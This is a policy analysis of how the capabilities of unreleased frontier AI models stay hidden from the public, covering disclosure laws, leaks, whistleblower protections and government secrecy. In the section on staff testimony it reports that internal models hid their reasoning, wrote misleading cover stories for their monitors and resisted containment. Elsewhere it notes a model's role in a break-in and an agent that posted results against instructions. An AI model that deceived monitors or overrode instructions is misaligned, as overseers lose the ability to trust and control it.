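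In California, confidentiality makes it hard to see whether developers comply with SB 53. The law doesn't require the state to publish a list of the companies that have sent summaries on internal use, and its annual report covers only incidents, so the public couldn't tell from official publications whether a developer had met its deadlines. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify which companies and models those definitions cover.

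### Trade secrets, rivals and verification

Developers have a fair claim to protect methods they spent heavily to create, but, as with METR's report, this is mainly an argument against publication, and the quarterly summaries are already secret. A regulator can also learn how good a model is without learning how the developer built it, although thieves could target the regulator's files. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle valuable secrets, but building secure facilities and hiring qualified people takes time.

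The objection that disclosure helps rivals is harder to dismiss, because the facts most useful to the public are also useful to competitors. A developer that learns a rival is six months ahead may spend more or take greater risks to catch up, even if it learns nothing about the rival's methods. Delaying publication reduces this harm but makes the information less useful to everyone.

The most serious objection to the present laws is that regulators can't check what they receive. Neither state law gives officials the evaluation data behind a summary or sets up independent verification. METR could tell that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration only because it had also read the private version. An official with only a summary couldn't have done so. The ban on misleading statements and SB 53's protection for some employees who report dangers provide some deterrent.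 But to measure anything themselves, regulators would need the underlying results and people able to interpret them.

### Proposals in Washington

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework under which companies would have to disclose to the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal, reported on 26 October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), came as a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

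In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had put forward a separate blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which called for confidential quarterly reports on the automation of AI research. The reports would include figures that auditors could check and an account of how much control people still had. Developers would report material changes within four business days instead of waiting for the next quarterly report, although somebody would still have to decide which changes were material. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

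Congress could also cut off the information that states now receive. A House draft described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* would override state laws on model development for three years, while requiring independent safety audits and incident reports. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California could lose its quarterly summaries on internal use unless Congress wrote a similar duty into the new law.

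## Leaks and whistleblowers: what staff said in November 2026

Employees can tell outsiders things that no law obliges their company to publish. On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these people, the unreleased models have become so powerful that many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely. Mills mentions people both inside and outside the companies, so some of the sources may not be employees.

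### Capability, control and plans

The sources said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than those on sale. Mills describes rapid gains in reasoning across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and breakthroughs that shocked researchers. But according to the article, no internal model yet far surpasses people in virtually every field. The article gives no test scores or dates for these claims.

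The claims about control are more specific. Sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher's warning that smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" is a forecast about later systems, so it shouldn't count as a test result. The sources disagreed about whether anyone can fix these problems.

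Public evidence supports the claims about control better than the claims about capability. OpenAI had already reported deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, and an unreleased model had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. Even readers who distrust every anonymous source therefore have some reason to believe the claims about control.

Mills reports a debate but no decision about future frontier models. Some people wanted to keep them for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course, in which the companies would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders could test those products, but would get only a lower bound on the capability of the models behind them. The debate hadn't stopped releases, since OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale a week earlier.

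OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility extends to how it trains and uses its own models, and that it was prepared to delay or withhold them despite the expense. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither reply confirms or disputes that the unreleased models are far stronger. This silence is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic's lawyers had reason to discourage comment so soon after the share sale, and a company with no stronger models in-house would be unlikely to want to admit it.

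### What two dozen sources can establish

By 24 November, outsiders already knew that the unreleased models existed, because METR had described three at Anthropic and OpenAI had included one of its own in a perplexity chart. The testimony added how people close to the companies rated these models, but "far more powerful" is hard to turn into a number. It could fairly describe a gap of 5 ECI points, which is about what known release lags suggest, or a gap of 15, which would be a surprise. By Epoch's rough conversion, a model 5 points ahead can handle tasks twice as long, and a model 15 points ahead can handle tasks eight times as long.

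The comparison may also have gone out of date. Anyone who spoke to Axios before 17 November was comparing OpenAI's internal models with the first GPT-6 Astra. If one of those internal models was GPT-6.2, its release had narrowed the gap before the article came out.

Insiders can misjudge models too. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced a supposed mathematical breakthrough by GPT-5 under their own names. METR put little weight on how much more productive Anthropic's employees felt with the best internal model.

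Colleagues also watch the same demonstrations and repeat the same rumours. Statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of r, the sources are worth about

independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty-five sources with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about seven independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to just under two, and adding more sources could not raise that number above two. Both correlations are invented, and readers can't estimate the real one without knowing how each source learned what they told Axios.

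Further articles don't necessarily add sources. Business Today and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* both retell the Axios report. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, wrote that attitudes among people he knows at AI companies began to shift in June, as models became more persistent and internal tests showed growing capabilities. His account may be separate evidence, or some of those people may also have talked to Axios.

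Anonymity makes these accounts harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether a source ran the tests or only heard about them, and can't check whether the source has been right before. The capability claim also covers both companies at once, so readers can't tell which is ahead. It is therefore almost no help in judging concentration, though it suggests that neither company has fallen far behind its own released products.

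The sources' motives could bias the account in either direction. Someone who wants training to stop has a reason to stress how alarming the models are. Employees with shares might gain from reports of extraordinary technology, or lose if those reports led the government to restrict it. Worried people are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. And 25 people would be less than 0.5% of the roughly 5,300 employees at Anthropic alone, so the number of sources alone can't show that "many" employees share the fear.

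A document would be better evidence than another interview. A leaked memo gave outsiders a figure for how heavily xAI was using its chips, and a leaked table of scores, with the names and dates of the tests, could give them similar evidence of a model's capability. A report from a second news organisation would help if it had its own sources and they had seen the results themselves. METR could check part of the claim about Anthropic because it saw internal scores up to October, but its terms let Anthropic remove those scores from anything METR publishes.

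Congress could also demand the results. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said after the Axios report that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. Unlike anonymous sources, witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and committees could subpoena the test data as well as ask people for their opinions of it.

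### How long can thousands of people keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long secrets last. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out within a few years, but the same arithmetic can apply to an AI model. Each of N insiders has a small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, and a single leak is enough. After t years,

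chance of exposure ≈ 1 − e^(−pNt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were exposed. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme that the National Security Agency (NSA) had run for about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. This gives a p of 4.09 × 10^−6, or about four in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same value. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, with 500 insiders, gives 2.45 × 10^−4, 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest value to favour the conspirators.

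Suppose a developer keeps a model hidden for a year and 2,000 people know how good it is. With the lowest p, pNt is 4.09 × 10^−6 × 2,000 × 1, or 0.0082, and the chance of exposure is 0.8%. With the FBI value of p, the chance is 39%. The table gives other cases, all with assumed numbers of insiders.

| Insiders and time | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, FBI p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 1 year | 0.02% | 1.2% |
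| 2,000 people, 6 weeks | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 people, 1 year | 0.8% | 39% |
| 2,000 people, 5 years | 4% | 91% |

The Axios report suggests that both values are much too low for AI companies. If 10,000 people knew about the two companies' unreleased models, and 25 of them talked to Axios within a year, the rate was 2.5 × 10^−3 per person per year. That is about 600 times Grimes's lowest value and ten times the FBI value. At that rate, a secret known to 2,000 people would have a 99% chance of coming out within a year.

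But the model treats exposure as all or nothing, and the people who talked to Axios confirmed only that the AI models exist and roughly how insiders rate them. They gave no measurements. Each kind of information would need its own p, and p seems to be far lower for test scores than for gossip, so a company can keep an AI model's capability hidden even after its existence leaks.

The model also assumes that each person decides independently, but one employee's decision to speak can encourage others, and one dismissal can frighten a whole department. It assumes that a warning works as soon as somebody gives it, but Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI before the scandal broke. The estimate of p also depends heavily on who counts as an insider. If only 1,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher.

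The full formula also uses the probability of a leak in one period as if it were a rate, so the answer depends on the length of the period. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calculates by the week and finds that a secret among 886,640 drug-company employees would have even odds of exposure after 11 weeks. His original yearly version would give 37 weeks. For a few thousand insiders and the lowest p, the difference is negligible.

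Selection is a more serious problem, since all three secrets in the estimate came out. If nine other secrets the size of PRISM had each lasted six years and never come out, there would be one exposure in 1.8 million person-years, and p would be about 5.6 × 10^−7, a seventh of Grimes's lowest value. Grimes accepts that selection may push his estimate up, but thinks his generous counts of insiders more than make up for it. Nobody can check this properly, because the best-kept secrets can't be counted. GCHQ's discovery of public-key encryption offers a small test, since the agency kept it secret for almost 28 years and then announced it. If 100 people knew, the chance of a leak over that time was 1% with the lowest p and 50% with the FBI value.

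### When AI replaces the people who might talk

If AI systems take over research, fewer people will know about each new model. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) gives the formula for a changing number of insiders. When p, each insider's yearly chance of exposing the secret, is small, the formula amounts to replacing N × t with the total person-years for which people hold the secret. If 2,000 people know at the start and the number halves every year, the total over five years is about 2,800 person-years instead of 10,000. With the FBI value of p, the chance of exposure falls from 91% to 50%.

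The chance that any one person leaks could change as well. People who lose their jobs to AI may be more willing to speak, but they will know only about older models. Those who remain will probably be senior and well paid, with more to lose. AI agents can leak too. One of OpenAI's posted its benchmark results on GitHub against instructions, but a developer can train its next agents not to do that. Grimes thinks secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. A leading developer with a small staff and a large AI workforce, as in the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, would therefore be especially safe from whistleblowers.

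Neither company had reached that point in 2026, when both were still recruiting. But the automation that widens the gap between internal and public systems could also reduce the number of people able to report it, so leaks may become less useful when outsiders need them more.

### What happened to people who spoke

AI companies use two kinds of contract to keep staff quiet. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal company information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even if they rely only on public facts.

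Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signatories feared came mostly from legal activity.

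A dismissal in January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell who is right, and that uncertainty alone may discourage employees from speaking.

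These are the cases that became public, so they may not be typical. The news would rarely cover an employee who raised a concern and got a good response, or one who signed an agreement and kept quiet.

### Legal protection and its limits

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal law protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, but protections for private-sector staff generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

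California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

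Little of what Axios reported on capability would qualify for protection under the act. The act doesn't cover an engineer who builds models but has no safety role. It also doesn't cover a report that an unreleased model is far stronger than the released one, unless safety staff can connect it with a catastrophe. Nor does it protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors but would not pay rewards.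 According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill. It also has support from both parties, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democrat, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. In late September Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. If this Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

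State bills have met resistance too. Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, an employee who thought the company had misled investors about a model could also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may pay for information about securities fraud. That wouldn't help someone who knew only that the company had a much better model it hadn't mentioned, since companies usually don't have to disclose such things.

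Even Grassley's bill would mostly move information from companies to officials. An employee who believed a model was dangerous could give Congress its test scores, which would be far more useful than the descriptions in Axios. The public would see those scores only if Congress published them, and if the government classified them, anyone who leaked them could go to prison.

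## State secrecy: the born-secret doctrine and the US framework of 2026

The US government can usually classify only information that it owns or controls. It claims an exception for information about how to build a nuclear weapon, which it considers secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from library books. AI has no equivalent exception, but in 2026 the government began reviewing unreleased models under rules that it won't publish, and in December newspapers reported that it had asked two developers to pause research on one subject.

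### How nuclear information is born secret

In 1940, physicists withheld their fission papers by private agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced such agreements with a legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into nuclear power but kept the category almost as broad. The government removes data from the category only when it decides that publication would be safe.

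This reverses the usual rule, under which most information is public unless an authorised official classifies it. Restricted Data is secret from the start and stays secret until an official releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase isn't in either Act. Neither Act makes an exception for people who work alone, so in principle a student who sketches a workable bomb design in a notebook may not show it to a friend. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country can get up to ten years in prison, and someone who intends that result can get life. The government can also ask a court to block publication.

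The government has applied the doctrine to private research. Around 1970, KMS Industries wanted to develop laser fusion with its own money. The Atomic Energy Commission treated part of the work as Restricted Data, and the company went ahead under a contract that kept that part classified.

### *United States v. Progressive*

The doctrine's one serious test in court began when Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, set out to explain in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and little scientific training. He read encyclopaedias and unclassified reports, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked on bombs. After about six months he had worked out the central idea, that radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate store of fusion fuel.

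In February 1979 the government obtained a draft, and the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check some technical details. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused. On 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which extended the ban until a full trial.

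The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the Pentagon Papers were about past events and no statute had authorised an injunction against them, while the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. He weighed the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

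The government then lost control of the information. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Over the summer Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, described his own reconstruction of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, three days after the appeals court heard arguments in the *Progressive* case. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

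The courts have therefore never settled whether the Constitution lets the government forbid people to publish what they have worked out for themselves. Warren's ruling was preliminary, and a trial judge's rulings don't bind other courts. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding it, the Supreme Court never heard it, and the government prosecuted no one.

The lawsuit also hurt the government by confirming that Morland was broadly right. A foreign weapons designer who came across the article in an obscure magazine would otherwise have had little reason to trust it.

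### What existing powers reach

The government has several legal ways to keep information secret, but each reaches only part of what a frontier AI company knows.

| Power | What it reaches | What it leaves open in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapon design, nuclear material and its use for energy, whoever creates the data | A model's general capability |
| Executive Order 13526 | Information that the government owns, controls, produces or pays someone to produce | Research that a company does for itself |
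| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions described in patent applications | Methods that a company never tries to patent, and test scores |
| Export controls | Transfers of unpublished technology abroad or to foreign nationals | Exchanges between Americans, and published information |
| Contracts and security clearances | Anyone who signs | Everyone else |

The law on Restricted Data already affects AI in one narrow way. If a chatbot produced a workable nuclear bomb design, the law would presumably treat the answer as secret, because it defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of author. A developer that wants to test for this ability needs the government's help, and detailed results are unlikely to be public.

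Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, governs most other classified information. It lets the government classify scientific matters that affect national security, which can include AI, but only if the government owns or controls the information. A model that OpenAI trains with its own money on rented chips doesn't meet that condition. If the NSA tests the model, however, the agency's scores belong to the government, which can classify them.

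The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors, including private ones, to keep a patent application secret if publishing it might harm national security. Roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had developed without classified information. The government withdrew it within a few months, after protests. But AI developers rarely need to patent their training methods. They can keep them as trade secrets, which the Act doesn't cover and the public can't see.

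Export controls treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so they can apply within a company's own laboratory. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the unpublished weights of the largest models, those trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Such controls restrict who may have a technology but don't stop a company from publishing its test scores.

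The government is most likely to win a secrecy case when it can rely on a contract. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, surrender the profits from his book even though the government didn't claim that it contained secrets. He had broken a promise to submit his writing for review. An AI company that wants classified work from the government has to make similar promises.

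### Could Congress make AI research born secret?

Congress would have to pass a new statute to make private AI research secret from its creation. The statute would need to define the protected information, specify who can release it, set penalties and probably compensate companies for work they could no longer sell.

The hardest part of a born-secret law for AI would be defining what it covers. Restricted Data is broad, but most people never encounter it. A category that covered all data on designing and training advanced AI would include university courses, thousands of published papers and the open-weight models that anyone can download. Congress could instead choose a narrower category, such as the weights of very large unreleased models or the results of tests for weapons-related abilities. But a narrow law would miss new training methods, whose importance is often unclear until others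 have tried them.

The theft argument is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for bombs. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model and needs only chips to run it, whereas a bomb design's thief still needs uranium or plutonium and a factory.

The First Amendment's protection of speech and the press would still be a serious obstacle. Courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, two of the justices in the majority would have required the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Publishing a more efficient training method would probably not meet that test, because most people who used the method would be building ordinary products. A broad law would also silence many researchers whose work endangers nobody, and a vague one would leave researchers unsure whether they had broken it.

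Courts haven't settled whether model weights count as speech. The closest precedents are about encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code without an export licence, but the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights for ideas, so the government could argue that weights are a tool rather than speech. Benchmark scores, which outsiders need most, are statements of fact and would probably have stronger constitutional protection than anything else a developer might want to publish about a secret model.

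### Voluntary review and compulsory withdrawal

The Trump administration has so far disclaimed any power to license models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order (14409) that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary review. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

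*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. At the rate of progress on Epoch's index, 30 days amount to about 1.2 points, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because trusted partners get access next and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before everyone else.

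The order does little about models that are used only inside their developers. The 30 days come just before a planned release, so the government has no set time to examine a model that stays internal. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, but they don't have to. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that excelled only at AI research might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps, including developers that decline to take part and reviews too short to find the risks.

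Ten days after the signing, the administration issued a compulsory export-control order against foreign access, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, it would have restricted internal use too. The order didn't classify anything, but it stopped independent testers from measuring a model that had been on sale for three days, as classification would have.

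Gold reports that OpenAI then agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as a step towards launching it publicly. According to an anonymous source in Gold's report, both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, which gave the public a small piece of evidence about its capability. The request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department, which left companies unsure who was in charge. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, described the government's approach as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

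### A framework of seven secret pages

The administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. But after a White House meeting with large technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan would exempt those models.

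CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. Sam Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". A company with a poor result could choose not to mention it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Writing for the organisation, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch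 is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without legislation. A truly voluntary review needs little legal authority, but the argument is stronger for approvals of individual customers, because a company that has just seen a rival switch off its best models may not feel free to refuse.

The first records arrived in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

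On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found, which was 30 records with 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement it had struck with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But in such lawsuits the government normally has to supply an index of what it is withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

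| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

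The earliest message in the index predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. They sent on average more than two such messages a week for 12 weeks. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so by invoking it the government is claiming that at least part of a set of rules for private companies is a state secret.

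The messages also show how company information can become classified. The government says it compiled the list of approved partners from confidential customer lists that the developers had submitted. A developer owns its customer list, but officials can classify a government message that includes names copied from it. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

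A federal agency can also stop publishing without classifying anything. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Congress had begun to ask in August why the centre's reports on particular systems had stopped. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year.

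On 29 September six companies signed the White House's one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. The milestones CNA lists don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

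### The NSA and the cryptography discoveries

A case in December gave the government a strong reason for secrecy. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of military and other sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which could break many current systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the accompanying guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken the older methods.

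The agencies didn't describe the discoveries. Anthropic had published theoretical results on one family of codes a few days earlier, but a US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning concerned something else. The official declined to name the companies, according to the *Journal*'s report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. By the next day, technology companies were backing the call for upgrades, PBS News reported in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

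The *New York Times* then reported that, before the warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the *Financial Times* also reported the request and that OpenAI had reportedly already isolated this research internally. It also says that the NSA had spent months using AI to test encryption standards and was keeping the results secret. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that private breakthroughs at both companies had prompted the warning.

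If the reports are right, the request resembles what happened when the NSA wanted IBM's work on differential cryptanalysis kept secret. IBM stayed quiet for about two decades without a born-secret law. A request would probably also avoid the constitutional objections if the companies were free to refuse. The coordinated team might bring the research within Executive Order 13526, because the government could classify what the team produced if it worked for the NSA under contract. Whether that has happened depends on unpublished terms.

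Outsiders learned that at least two companies had found weaknesses that the government took seriously. This gives a lower bound on what the companies' researchers and internal models can do together, but a very loose one, because the public doesn't know which systems are affected, how bad the weaknesses are or how much of the work the models did.

### Is the secrecy worth it?

The case for delaying publication of the cryptographic discoveries is strong. Attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists, and operators need time to replace vulnerable systems. Publishing the method before they have done so would help attackers more than operators. A similar argument applies to weights and to training methods that would let a hostile state catch up. Withholding even one number can matter, as it may have with Fermi's figure for carbon.

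The case for secrecy is much weaker for capability scores. A rival can't build a model from its score on Epoch's index. The score might encourage a thief or speed up a race, which are real risks, but the government accepts similar risks elsewhere. In 2010 it announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile but kept their designs secret. It could similarly publish how far the best internal models are ahead of the released ones without revealing their training methods.

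Secrecy also protects less when others can make the same discovery. American classification wouldn't bind developers in China, two of which were within six months of the leader on Epoch's August scores. And the Congressional Research Service warns that moving sensitive details into government files creates a new target for spies.

The main argument against secrecy is that it weakens accountability. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. An official could favour one developer, or a developer could mislead an official, and nobody outside could object. The rules may already favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government mostly left out open-source developers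 when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it published.

Secrecy could, in particular, hide the concentration of capability in a few developers. If the government classified the internal models of three developers and let only those three, as cleared contractors, see each other's safety findings, they might pull ahead of everyone else. Public rankings would still show a close race between the models on sale, and competition authorities and most members of Congress would see the same misleading rankings.

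### Officials who see more than the public

Some officials could know far more under this arrangement than they do now. If several developers submit unreleased models and the NSA runs the same classified benchmark on all of them, the agency can rank the developers' internal systems. Public rankings can't compare those systems, and METR chose not to rank them when it had the chance. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, who may then use systems that the public can't.

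The ranking would still cover only cyber abilities and only the models that developers chose to submit. The government might also be poor at interpreting what it received, given how little it spends on its own testing centre. Classified results are easy to overrate because so few people can criticise them.

### What classification would close and what it would leave

At present different people control the different sources of evidence. A developer can turn away an evaluator, but it can't stop a victim from reporting a break-in or a satellite from photographing a building. Outsiders can therefore check one source against another. If the government classified unreleased frontier models and everything about their capability, it would cut off most of these sources at once:

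| Source of evidence | What would close | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public rankings | Any score for a classified model | Scores of models on sale |
| Outside evaluators | Public reports, and access for anyone without a clearance | News that a review took place |
| Developers' own figures | Charts that include internal models | Figures for released models |
| Proofs and incidents | Credit to a named internal model | Victims' reports |
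| Publications and hiring | Papers and detailed job advertisements | The silence itself |
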